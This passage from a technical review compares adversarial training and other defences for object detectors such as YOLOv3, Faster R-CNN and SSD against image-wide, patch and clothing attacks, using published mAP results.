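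Winter and colleagues report that none of the attacks they kept transfers well to modern transformer detectors such as DINO, a successor to DETR. OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN lowered DINO's mAP by only 15.4%, but they lowered the original DETR's by 93.4%. DETR is also a transformer detector, but it shares its ResNet-50 backbone with Faster R-CNN, while DINO uses a Swin transformer. When Winter and colleagues made the images on a Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone, DINO's mAP fell by 40.2%. Much of the gap between DINO and DETR seems to come from the backbone rather than the transformer design of the head.

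### Training on one attack or a mix

For the defence experiments, Winter and colleagues took YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors already trained on COCO and trained them further on attacked VOC 2007 images, for 50 epochs and 20 epochs respectively. They generated the EBAD and OSFD images using the detector they were about to train. For CAA they used both detectors, and for Phantom Sponges they used YOLOv3, regardless of which one they were training. In a mixed training set, each original photograph appeared once, altered by one attack.

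The attacked images were generated and stored before training. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image, or about 61 hours for the roughly 5,000 training images. Generating new ones for each of YOLOv3's 50 training passes would have taken more than four months on one graphics processor.

The table gives mAP for both detectors. The EBAD test uses ε = 50, and the OSFD test uses images made on the same type of detector.

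| Trained further on | YOLOv3, clean | YOLOv3, EBAD | YOLOv3, OSFD | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, EBAD | Faster R-CNN, OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 80.4 | 30.2 | 3.6 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 78.1 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 74.9 | 64.5 | 33.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 67.4 |
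| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 65.8 |
| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD | 70.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 64.8 | 60.6 |

Training on EBAD leaves a large weakness to OSFD, and training on OSFD leaves a smaller one to EBAD. Training on the mix with 75% OSFD nearly removes both weaknesses. On YOLOv3, the detector trained on this mix comes within 1.2 points of the EBAD-trained detector under EBAD and within 0.2 points of the OSFD-trained detector under OSFD. On Faster R-CNN, the gaps are 2.4 and 1.6 points.

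Winter and colleagues tested YOLOv3 against eight attacks. Its lowest score was 64.8 after training on this mix, 53.5 after training on OSFD alone and 49.4 after training on EBAD alone. Training on the mix with 75% EBAD gave a slightly higher lowest score, 65.5, but reduced accuracy on clean images more.

Phantom Sponges is a poor attack to train on. The detector trained on it scores 73.0 against the same attack, close to its clean score, but only 27.3 against OSFD. Phantom Sponges adds the same perturbation to every image, so the detector may just learn to ignore that pattern.

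### Adding clean images

Winter and colleagues also replaced some of the attacked training images with clean ones to try to recover clean accuracy. On YOLOv3, reducing the share of CAA images from 100% to 25% raised the clean score only from 72.2 to 74.2, while the score under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. They conclude that it is better to attack every training image.

The results were less regular with OSFD images. YOLOv3 scored 73.5 on clean images when all its training images were OSFD, 71.8 when half were OSFD and the rest clean, and 74.1 when a quarter were OSFD. There is no obvious reason for the even split to give the worst result, so differences of about 2 points may be due to chance. Training on a mix of OSFD, CAA and clean images also gave a slightly lower score on clean images than training on an even mix of OSFD and CAA (71.7 against 72.2).

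The case for attacking every training image is weaker on Faster R-CNN. Attacking only 25% of the images with OSFD, instead of all of them, raised the clean score from 74.5 to 77.8 and the score under EBAD from 51.5 to 55.7, but lowered the score under OSFD from 67.4 to 58.0. An engineer who worries more about mislabeling than about OSFD might prefer the 25% set.

### Does it matter that the errors differ?

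Winter and colleagues think the mix works because the two attacks cause different errors. In their account, training on OSFD helps the detector locate objects under attack, and training on EBAD helps it classify them. Their two measures give this explanation some support. The YOLOv3 scores below include the even mix because the published table seems to have the labels of the two uneven mixes swapped.

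| Trained further on | Merged AP, EBAD | CSR, EBAD | Merged AP, OSFD | CSR, OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 72.8 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 66.4 |
| OSFD | 66.6 | 62.7 | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Half of each | 72.5 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 77.3 |

Under EBAD, the OSFD-trained detector scores 6.2 points lower than the EBAD-trained one in merged AP and 11.2 points lower in CSR, so its main weakness is classifying objects. Under OSFD, the EBAD-trained detector scores 16.3 points lower than the OSFD-trained one in merged AP and 11.7 points lower in CSR, so its main weakness is finding objects. The detector trained on the mix nearly matches the better of the two in every column.

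However, training on the mix includes both test attacks, which would help even if they caused the same errors. CAA can help check this because, like EBAD, it causes mislabeling. If the benefit comes from covering different kinds of error, adding CAA to OSFD should protect against EBAD nearly as well as adding EBAD does. In the next table, three quarters of the training images are always OSFD, and only the last quarter changes. The scores are mAP under EBAD at ε = 50.

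| Last quarter of the training set | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| More OSFD | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| Clean images | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 64.8 | 62.1 |

On YOLOv3, adding CAA gives less than half the gain of adding EBAD. On Faster R-CNN, adding CAA does no better than adding clean photographs. So mixing in a second kind of error is not enough by itself, and most of the benefit seems to come from training on EBAD in particular, or on an attack as strong as EBAD at ε = 50.

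Testing on attacks left out of the mix is a fairer way to see whether variety helps. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) does this with classifiers that recognize faked images, training them on two attacks and testing them on a third. Winter and colleagues' mix of OSFD and EBAD contains neither CAA nor Phantom Sponges, so their results allow a similar comparison, although they didn't design the experiment for it. On YOLOv3, the mix with 75% OSFD scored 69.6 under CAA at ε = 30, compared with 65.1 for training on OSFD alone, 66.8 for EBAD alone and 66.3 for CAA itself. Under Phantom Sponges, it scored 67.4, about 2 points more than training on either OSFD or EBAD alone.

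These gains are the best evidence that variety helps, but they are small and almost disappear on Faster R-CNN. On that detector, the mix scored 68.8 under CAA, compared with 68.6 for EBAD training, and 68.6 under Phantom Sponges, compared with 68.0 for OSFD training. Winter and colleagues also didn't train on a mix of EBAD and CAA, so their results don't show how well two attacks with similar effects work together.

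### Unequal budgets

The attacks differ greatly in strength, and the meaning of ε varies between them. In EBAD it limits the total change to each pixel value, while in CAA it is the size of a single step, so the total change can be much larger. Winter and colleagues measured the finished images on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They also report LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person by comparing the features that an image-recognition network computes for each.

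| Attack | Main errors | Largest pixel change, average | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | Wrong labels | 10 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | Wrong labels | 50 | 0.62 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | Wrong labels, some false objects | 56 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | Missing and false objects, wrong labels | 7 | 0.20 |
| Phantom Sponges | False objects | 90 | 0.23 |

Winter and colleagues found that perturbations were hard to see when LPIPS was below 0.2 and visible when it was above 0.3. EBAD visibly distorts the image at ε = 50. Cai, Tan and Asif, who developed EBAD, tested it on detectors only up to ε = 30.

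The strength of the training attack alone can make a large difference. When Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on EBAD at ε = 10 instead of 50, which kept the kind of error the same, its score fell from 66.0 to 39.3 under EBAD at ε = 50, and from 49.4 to 36.9 under OSFD. Training on the stronger mislabeling attack therefore improved resistance even to OSFD, which mainly hides objects and adds false ones. CAA at ε = 30 is also much less visible than EBAD at ε = 50, which may be why it worked less well in the mix.

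OSFD has the smallest pixel changes in the benchmark but is among the most damaging attacks, so ranking them by budget alone would be misleading. Winter and colleagues use it to argue that the largest pixel change is a poor guide to visibility, since OSFD changes pixels less than EBAD at ε = 10 but has a higher LPIPS. Part of the difference in LPIPS comes from resizing, because OSFD resizes images before attacking them and Winter and colleagues resized them back before computing LPIPS. They report an average $\ell_2$ norm of 8,256 for these images. A typical VOC image of 500 by 375 pixels has 562,500 colour values, and changing every one by 7 would give a norm of only $7\sqrt{562{,}500} = 5{,}250$. Resizing must therefore have changed the images as well, and LPIPS would count those changes.

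### Fixed test images

Winter and colleagues don't say whether they made new test attacks for each defended detector. Their results suggest that they reused attack images made for the undefended detectors.

Further training on clean images raised YOLOv3's score under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Ordinary training shouldn't give much protection against attacks made for the new weights, so a simple explanation is that it moved the weights away from those the attack had exploited. Winter and colleagues instead attribute the gain to a closer match between the training and test photographs, since the detector had trained only on COCO before. But a closer match should also have raised the score on clean images, which stayed at 75.8.

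Some defended detectors score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The EBAD-trained YOLOv3, for example, scores 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under EBAD at ε = 10, so EBAD at that setting is not an effective attack on this detector.

Generating new attacks would also have been slow. OSFD alone would take about 60 hours for the 4,952 test images, and Winter and colleagues trained more than 20 versions of each detector.

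If the test images were fixed, the scores probably overstate the detectors' robustness. Li and colleagues' best Faster R-CNN scored 32.2 under PGD with a budget of 8, while a Faster R-CNN trained with Winter and colleagues' mix scored 62.1 under EBAD with a budget of 50. EBAD's narrower goal may explain some of the gap, and the higher score doesn't show that Winter and colleagues' detector is more robust.

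Fixed test images could also favour the mix, because the same attacks on the same undefended detector would have produced both the training and the test images. A detector could do well by learning to ignore patterns typical of those attacks, but a new attack on its own weights might use different patterns. Winter and colleagues could test this by running OSFD and EBAD again on the detectors they trained on OSFD, on EBAD and on the mix.

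### The missing vanishing attack

The benchmark has no attack designed only to hide objects. OSFD partly fills this gap because it makes the original objects hard to detect, but it also adds false boxes. Neither the training nor the tests show how a detector trained on the mix would handle an attack that only makes a pedestrian disappear.

Winter and colleagues left out vanishing attacks because TOG's version transferred poorly and they found no recent one of the right kind with public code. EBAD could have supplied a vanishing attack, since its method works with any false output, including an empty one. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an earlier paper on attacking several models at once, includes experiments with vanishing attacks on detectors. A version of EBAD that targets an empty output would use the same detectors and budget as the mislabeling attack. Training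 on each version separately and on both together would show much more directly whether mixing different errors helps.

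## The case that pixel-wide attacks are too narrow a training set

Most of the training attacks described so far make faint changes across the whole image, so an attacker would need access to the image after the camera has taken it. Someone who prints a pattern can change only part of the scene, but can use almost any colours. The pattern can go on a sheet of cardboard or cover a whole set of clothes, usually to hide a person or a car from the detector. Critics argue that training on faint, image-wide changes leaves a detector open to these physical attacks.

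The concern began with image classifiers. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) found that adversarial training gave only limited protection against eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers that disguise stop signs.

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues had trained on image-wide attacks found people under four other attacks. AdvPatch puts a flat patch on each person, and AdvTshirt puts one on a shirt that bends with the body. AdvTexture covers the clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT does the same in camouflage colours. The tests simulate all four on a computer, with patterns optimized against the detector being tested. The scores are AP50.

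| Attack | No defence | Image-wide training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| NumbOD (faint, image-wide) | 12.3 | 93.3 |
| AdvPatch | 37.0 | 55.5 |
| AdvTshirt | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| AdvTexture | 0.2 | 29.1 |
| AdvCaT | 0.3 | 39.6 |

Training on image-wide attacks almost eliminates the effect of NumbOD but barely helps against the shirt patch. The table somewhat overstates this difference, because NumbOD is a weak attack on this detector. In Li and colleagues' own tests, PGD on the classification loss roughly halved the detector's AP50 on COCO.

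The weakness also depends on what the attacker knows. Zhang and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained detector on videos of people wearing real clothes with AdvTexture and AdvCaT patterns, designed to attack an undefended Faster R-CNN. The undefended detector scored 0.2 on AdvTexture and 5.9 on AdvCaT, while the trained one scored 99.0 and 100. Image-wide training protected the detector against these clothes, but not against new patterns designed to attack it.

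### Patches and faint noise together

PBCAT, short for patch-based composite adversarial training, adds strong local patches to the usual faint noise. Its perturbation is

$$\delta = M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty \le 64, \quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le 4$$

with both limits in levels out of 255. The noise $\delta_g$ covers the whole image, while the mask $M$ confines the patch perturbation $\delta_p$ to small areas on the objects. Training repeats these steps:

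1. Give each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch. Pick a random position near the centre of its box and make the patch a square with sides 0.28 times the box's diagonal.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the 32 where the loss gradient is largest on average.
3. Add the patches and the noise to the image, and compute the detector's whole loss.
4. Run one backward pass, then change the weights to lower the loss and both perturbations to raise it.

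For a person in a 100-by-200-pixel box, the patch is 63 pixels wide, and the 32 squares cover about a tenth of the box. The random position matters because a patch in a fixed place would reveal where the edges of the box are.

Choosing squares by gradient also saves computation. One earlier method for classifiers tries several patch positions at every attack step. For an image with ten objects, using ten attack steps and four candidate positions, it would need 500 passes through the network for each update. PBCAT needs one, because it uses FreeAT. Training a Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours, compared with 34 for image-wide training.

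These training patches differ from the physical attacks in the tests. They change pixels by at most 64 levels and adapt to each image, while an AdvPatch pattern can use any colours and has to work on every image. AdvTexture and AdvCaT also cover a much larger area. *PBCAT* therefore tests whether robustness carries over to attacks the detector has not trained on.

### Results against patches and clothing

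The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN, again with physical attacks optimized against each detector. The rows for patches alone and for square patches with noise show PBCAT with parts removed.

| Training | Clean images | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Worse of two, image-wide | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Whole-loss, image-wide | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
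| Patches alone | Not given | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches with noise | Not given | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT scores 17 to 30 points higher than image-wide whole-loss training under the three attacks and half a point lower on clean images. The worse-of-two detector had no adversarially pretrained backbone, so its lower scores are weak evidence about the choice of loss.

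Training on patches alone gives no protection, even against patches. Adding faint noise across the image raises the score under AdvPatch from 35.4 to 72.8, so much of PBCAT's protection comes from image-wide attacks. Training on square patches with noise also does worse against both adversarial textures, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, than image-wide training without patches. When PBCAT divides the patches into smaller squares and selects some at random, it scores 47.0 under AdvCaT, which beats image-wide training, but only 14.2 under AdvTexture. Only versions that use gradients to choose the squares beat image-wide training against both textures.

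That advantage is sensitive to the settings. Under AdvTexture, the score falls to 19.0 if PBCAT keeps the top 70% of squares instead of the top half. Treating every pixel as its own square lowers the AdvTexture score to 20.4 but raises the AdvCaT score to 59.4. The final configuration scores 60.2 under AdvTexture in some of the paper's tables and 63.3 in others. All these comparisons use the same three attacks as the final test, so the chosen settings may suit those attacks better than new ones.

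*PBCAT* also reports results for the one-stage FCOS and the transformer DN-DETR. The "PGD patch" column shows results on COCO when the attack computes a separate small patch for each object.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | PGD patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | None | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| FCOS | Whole-loss, image-wide | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 | 26.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 | 27.8 |
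| DN-DETR | None | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| DN-DETR | Whole-loss, image-wide | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 32.0 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 | 32.7 |

Against AdvPatch on the Inria data, a set of photographs of people, FCOS scores 58.0 with PBCAT. That is 28.1 points more than with image-wide training, but only 4.1 more than with no defence. Image-wide training may have made FCOS more vulnerable to patches, or the attack may have failed to find an effective patch for the undefended version. The AdvTexture results are more convincing, since FCOS scores zero there with no defence and 55.1 with PBCAT.

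Against PGD patches, which resemble PBCAT's training patches more closely than the other attacks do, PBCAT leads image-wide training by 7 points on Faster R-CNN but by only about 1 point on FCOS and DN-DETR. Part of the reason may be that the training patches for FCOS and DN-DETR were weaker, with a limit of 32 levels instead of 64.

### Blurring patches before detection

Zhang and colleagues keep the image-wide training and remove the patches in a separate step. They use wavelets to split the image into coarse and fine detail, then blur any area where the detail is unusually strong. With this step, the Faster R-CNN trained on image-wide attacks scored 88.0 under AdvPatch, 70.1 under AdvTexture and 54.6 under AdvCaT. PBCAT scores about 10 points lower under AdvPatch and AdvTexture and 2 points higher under AdvCaT.

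The comparison is fairer than most because both papers come from the same laboratory and their scores for the detector trained on image-wide attacks differ by at most 1.5 points. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 patch defences and found the usual evaluations inconsistent and incomplete. Blurring needs no retraining, but it raised the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds.

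An attacker could try to avoid the blurring by using a pattern with little detail. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a pattern must be faint, and that image-wide training already handles faint patterns. But they prove only that faint changes have weak wavelet detail, not that changes with weak detail must be faint. A broad area of smooth colour can differ greatly from the clothes underneath and still contain almost no detail. This may be one reason the score is lowest under AdvCaT, which has to use camouflage colours.

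How well blurring works also depends on the training. With blurring, an ordinary Faster R-CNN scored only 15.9 under AdvTexture and 4.7 under AdvCaT. Image-wide training may be too narrow on its own, but it covers attacks that blurring misses.

### A new patch for each new detector

Once a detector has learned to resist one patch, an attacker can design another for it. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, repeated this cycle for several rounds on YOLOv10. They designed a first-order patch to attack the undefended detector, trained the detector on that patch, then designed a second-order patch for its new weights, and so on.

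Each patch lowers the detector's confidence that a person is present, and has to work at many sizes and angles. During training, each person has a 25% chance of carrying a patch. Bayer and colleagues compared using one new patch per round with using three. They also compared training on only the newest patches with keeping all the earlier ones too.

Any patch hides part of a person, so they measured the damage relative to plain grey patches of the same size. Average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey patches. With one new patch per round and no earlier ones, adversarial patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most.

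When each round added three new patches, a detector trained only on the newest patches did worse against the previous round's patches than its predecessor had. Keeping the earlier patches in the training set fixed this. Later detectors were more robust on average, but they still scored lower with new patches than with grey ones. Second-order patches also did more damage than first-order ones to 21 undefended YOLO models, so the extra rounds had produced patches whose effect was not limited to one detector.

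Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough, but their experiment supports this only for training on a small set of fixed patches. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to make, and the largest training set contained only 15. PBCAT regenerates its patches throughout training, so the detector has less chance to memorize them.

Both methods can also train the detector to make a false association. In *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) warn that when adversarial patterns keep appearing on people, a detector may start to treat the patterns as evidence of a person. A patch on an empty wall could then produce a false detection. PBCAT puts its strong patches only on objects, and its three physical tests put patterns only on people, so those tests would not reveal this problem. Bayer and colleagues also put patches at random places in their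 test images, which lowers the score of a detector that has learned this association.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A more ambitious proposal is to build robustness into the network, so that it does not depend on a chosen attack. Lébé and colleagues do this with LipSSD, an SSD whose class scores can change only slowly as the image changes. A network $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$ if, for every image $x$ and perturbation $\delta$,

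$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

With $K = 1$, a perturbation of norm 3 can move the list of class scores by a distance of at most 3, whatever loss the attacker used to find it.

The constants of successive layers multiply, so Lébé and colleagues constrain the layers one by one. A convolution's constant is its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. Capping that value at 1 is enough for the bound, but the layer may then shrink most inputs. A signal halved in each of ten layers would be about a thousand times weaker. LipSSD therefore keeps all the singular values close to 1. It also replaces the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with one that only reorders values within small groups.

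LipSSD's Lipschitz constraint is incomplete. One pooling layer has a constant of 3, which loosens the bound, and the box head is unconstrained because it is unclear how well constrained networks can predict coordinates. LipSSD therefore offers no guarantee about the final boxes.

The temperature $\tau$ in the classification loss controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. The loss multiplies the class scores by $\tau$ before converting them into probabilities. If the correct class leads the only other class by 2, its probability is 0.88 with $\tau = 1$ and 0.99995 with $\tau = 5$. At a high temperature, even a small lead gives almost no loss, so training concentrates on examples that are still wrong. A low temperature encourages wider leads, which are harder for an attack to reverse.

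A looser version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers to improve accuracy, but this makes the constant larger. The table compares it with worse-of-two training on VOC under a perturbation norm of 5, which is about 2.5 levels per value if the change is spread evenly. Adversarial training used a norm of 1 and only the classification-loss and box-loss attacks. The last three rows are TOG attacks.

| Attack | SSD | SSD, worse of two | SLipSSD | SLipSSD, worse of two |
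|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification-loss | 0.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Box-loss | 1.7 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 0.7 | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing | 0.9 | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Mislabeling | 0.5 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

At almost the same clean accuracy, adversarial training is far more robust than SLipSSD under every attack, including the four not used in training. This counts against the idea that a constrained design can replace training on a chosen attack. Combining the two methods looks better than adversarial training alone. It loses 1 to 4 points under the two training attacks but gains 2 to 5 under DAG, fabrication and vanishing, and 15 under mislabeling.

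Ordinary training choices also affect the results. When Lébé and colleagues followed Zhang and Wang's original recipe, the adversarially trained SSD scored 46.6 on clean images and 7.5 under the classification-loss attack. Removing batch normalization and changing the optimizer raised these scores to 64.1 and 16.8.

The stricter LipSSD is more robust than SLipSSD but has a clean score of only 56.6 on VOC, 22 points below the ordinary SSD. At a norm of 3, it scores 16.6 under the classification-loss attack and 37.4 under the vanishing attack. The constraint prevents training from starting with ordinary pretrained weights, which may explain part of the lower clean score.

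The clean score drops much less on simpler tasks. On KITTI's three-class driving scenes, it falls only from 79.8 to 76.8. Under the box-loss attack, LipSSD scores 70.4 at a norm of 1 and 48.9 at a norm of 3, while the ordinary SSD scores 27.5 and 7.0. On the runway images of LARD, the clean score drops by only 0.3 points, but LipSSD scores just 22.4 under the classification-loss attack at a norm of 1. Lébé and colleagues did not compare LipSSD with adversarial training on either dataset.

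They did not test patches either, and the bound gives little assurance against them. Suppose a patch of 60 by 60 pixels changes each of its 10,800 colour values by half the full range. The perturbation's norm is then $0.5\sqrt{10{,}800} \approx 52$, more than ten times the largest norm in the table. The bound limits how much the scores can change per unit of perturbation, so it still allows a large change for a perturbation of this size.

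### Patches on other objects

In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) also avoid training on attacks, but they do test their defense against patches. For each video frame, a small network turns random numbers into slight changes to a detector's weights, creating ten different detectors. Each detector also shuffles the pixels in its own way. AdROD merges their detections, so a patch has to fool many detectors that the attacker cannot know in advance.

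The tests include a detector trained on patches placed on stop signs. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly. The table gives success rates in percent for patches designed to attack the undefended detector.

| Attack | No defence | Training on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 patch | 70 | 15 | 18 |
| Person, rectangular patch | 69 | 68 | 17 |
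| Person, square patch | 59 | 65 | 9 |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 73 | 48 | 20 |
| Car, fixed patch | 91 | 61 | 25 |

Training on stop-sign patches protects the detection of stop signs, helps partly with cars and traffic lights, and doesn't help with people. So a patch attack can also be too narrow a training set. But the comparison favours AdROD, because PBCAT trains on patches for all 80 COCO classes and might transfer better.

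AdROD's AP50 on clean images was 54.1, compared with 56.2 for the ordinary detector, and it took 13 times as long per image. A second version, which switches on the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, took about 5 times as long under attack. When the attacker knew everything except the random numbers, the success rate of another stop-sign patch rose only from 20% to 26%. Wu and colleagues designed AdROD to counter attacks that hide or mislabel real objects, and it does not address false objects.

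### Still adversarial training

PBCAT's success also supports adversarial training. The attack still raises the detector's whole loss, and training still lowers it. The main change is which perturbations the attack may use. *PBCAT* concludes that adversarial training remains one of the most promising defences against physical attacks. Its results therefore count much more against training on faint noise alone than against training on attacks in general.

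It is also unclear which loss the attack should raise. The patches and clothes in the tests are meant to hide people, while PBCAT trains on an attack that can cause any error. Training on an attack that raised only the classification loss, or lowered the loss for a target with no objects, might prepare the detector better for those patches and clothes. *PBCAT* does not compare these versions, so it does not show that its gains come from attacking the whole loss.

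## Can training on one attack protect against the others?

Researchers disagree about which attack to train on. They dispute whether attacking the classification and box-regression losses separately gives better training images than attacking their sum, and whether robustness to one attack carries over to others. A short proof settles part of the first question, and experiments on image classifiers and multi-task networks provide evidence on both.

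### An exact attack on the whole loss

Let $B$ be the set of all images within the perturbation budget. Zhang and Wang define two smaller sets inside it. $S_{cls}$ holds the images in $B$ with the highest possible classification loss, and $S_{box}$ those with the highest possible box-regression loss. Worse-of-two training picks the image with the highest total loss from these two sets. Since both lie inside $B$,

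$$\max_{x' \in S_{cls} \cup S_{box}} L_{det}(x') \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B} L_{det}(x')$$

An exact attack on the whole loss therefore always reaches a total at least as high as the worse-of-two rule does. Invented numbers show how it can reach a higher one:

| Image in $B$ | Classification loss | Box-regression loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest classification loss | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Highest box-regression loss | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
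| Highest total | 4.6 | 1.7 | 6.3 |

Under the rule, the detector trains on the image with a total of 5.8. The image with a total of 6.3 isn't a candidate, because it is a compromise that maximizes neither loss.

But the rule can fall short by at most the smaller of the two separate maxima, here 2.0. Neither loss can be negative, so the rule reaches a total loss of at least the larger maximum, here 5.0, and no image's total loss can exceed their sum, here 7.0. SSD's box-regression loss tends to be small, so an exact version of the rule would fall only slightly short on SSD, though it could never exceed the maximum total loss.

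If worse-of-two training really is better, the reason may be that practical attacks are too inexact for the inequality to hold, or that total loss predicts detection accuracy poorly.

### Why the rule might still win

Zhang and Wang blame conflicting gradients for the poor results of whole-loss training, but conflict alone doesn't make a single whole-loss step weak. In the earlier example with four pixel values, the summed gradients were +0.9, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.1. If the loss were linear, a whole-loss step of one level would raise the total by 1.7, a classification-loss step by 1.5 and a box-loss step by 0.3. The whole-loss step can raise the total by less than the others only if the loss curves within the budget, so that the gradient at the starting point doesn't give the best step.

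When that happens, the worse-of-two rule benefits from trying two directions and keeping the stronger attack. A fair comparison would also give the whole-loss attack two tries, from different random starting points.

If this explanation is right, the rule's advantage should shrink as attacks take more and smaller steps. The results roughly agree. Under the classification-loss attack, the rule led by almost 11 points in Zhang and Wang's one-step experiment and by about 5 in Chen, Kung and Chen's ten-step experiment, but it had no lead in the retest by Li and colleagues. The lead disappeared on SSD as well as on Faster R-CNN, with 19.6 for worse-of-two training and 20.7 for whole-loss training. These experiments also differ in other ways, so the trend is only suggestive.

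The other explanation is that a whole-loss attack might waste much of its budget on objects the detector already mislabels, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. For example, lowering the probability of the correct class on such an object from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6. If this explanation is right, the rule's advantage should persist under better optimization, but it did not in the retest. Capping the losses should also help whole-loss training, as it did for Chen, Kung and Chen, but caps keep one loss from dominating the other too, so that gain fits both explanations. Worse-of-two training chooses between its images by total loss, so it can't avoid the problem entirely.

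Inexact optimization is the better explanation so far. One could test this directly by running both attacks on the same detector and recording the total loss and mAP under each. If the worse-of-two images had a higher total loss, the whole-loss attack would be failing to maximize total loss. If they had a lower total loss but also a lower mAP, total loss would be a poor objective for reducing mAP.

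### A comparison on three separate tasks

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, made a similar comparison outside detection. They used a network with one backbone and three outputs. For each pixel of an indoor photograph, it predicts a class (semantic segmentation), a distance (depth) and the direction the surface faces. They attacked each loss alone, the sum of the losses, and a balanced version that divides each task's gradient by its current loss:

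$$\sum_i \frac{1}{L_i} \nabla_x L_i$$

They then trained the network on each attack and tested it against all of them with a budget of 8. Each score is the percentage by which an attack worsens performance, averaged over the tasks, so lower is better.

| Training attack | Segmentation attack | Surface attack | Depth attack | Sum | Balanced sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 53.4 | 105.7 | 58.8 | 88.5 |
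| Segmentation | 14.7 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| Surface direction | 20.2 | 10.6 | 25.5 | 25.8 | 29.3 |
| Depth | 16.6 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Sum | 13.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 16.0 | 16.6 |
| Balanced sum | 13.6 | 6.0 | 12.8 | 16.0 | 16.6 |

On the undefended network, attacking the summed loss does only slightly more than half as much damage as attacking depth alone, because the segmentation gradient dominates. This supports Zhang and Wang's diagnosis that the sum is unbalanced. Yet training on the sum protects better against all five attacks than training on any single loss. Balancing the sum makes the attack on the undefended network much stronger but changes the results of training by at most 0.4 points. An attack that does more damage to an undefended network is therefore not necessarily better for training.

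Of the five methods, training on surface attacks protects least against surface attacks. Box-only training of detectors had a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a rule that picks the most damaging of the single-loss attacks, so the comparison is better evidence about attacking one loss than about choosing between several.

They also measured how far an attack on one task spreads to the others, by dividing the damage to the other tasks by the damage to the target task. For segmentation attacks, this ratio rose from 0.02 with three separate networks to 0.46 with a fully shared backbone. This is consistent with the spillover between labels and boxes in detectors.

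### Training on several kinds of perturbation

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied classifiers that face several kinds of attack. With $A_k(x)$ as the image that attack $k$ produces from $x$, they compared two ways of training on $n$ attacks:

$$\text{Maximum:}\ \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\max_k L(\theta, A_k(x), y)\right] \qquad \text{Average:}\ \min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_k L(\theta, A_k(x), y)\right]$$

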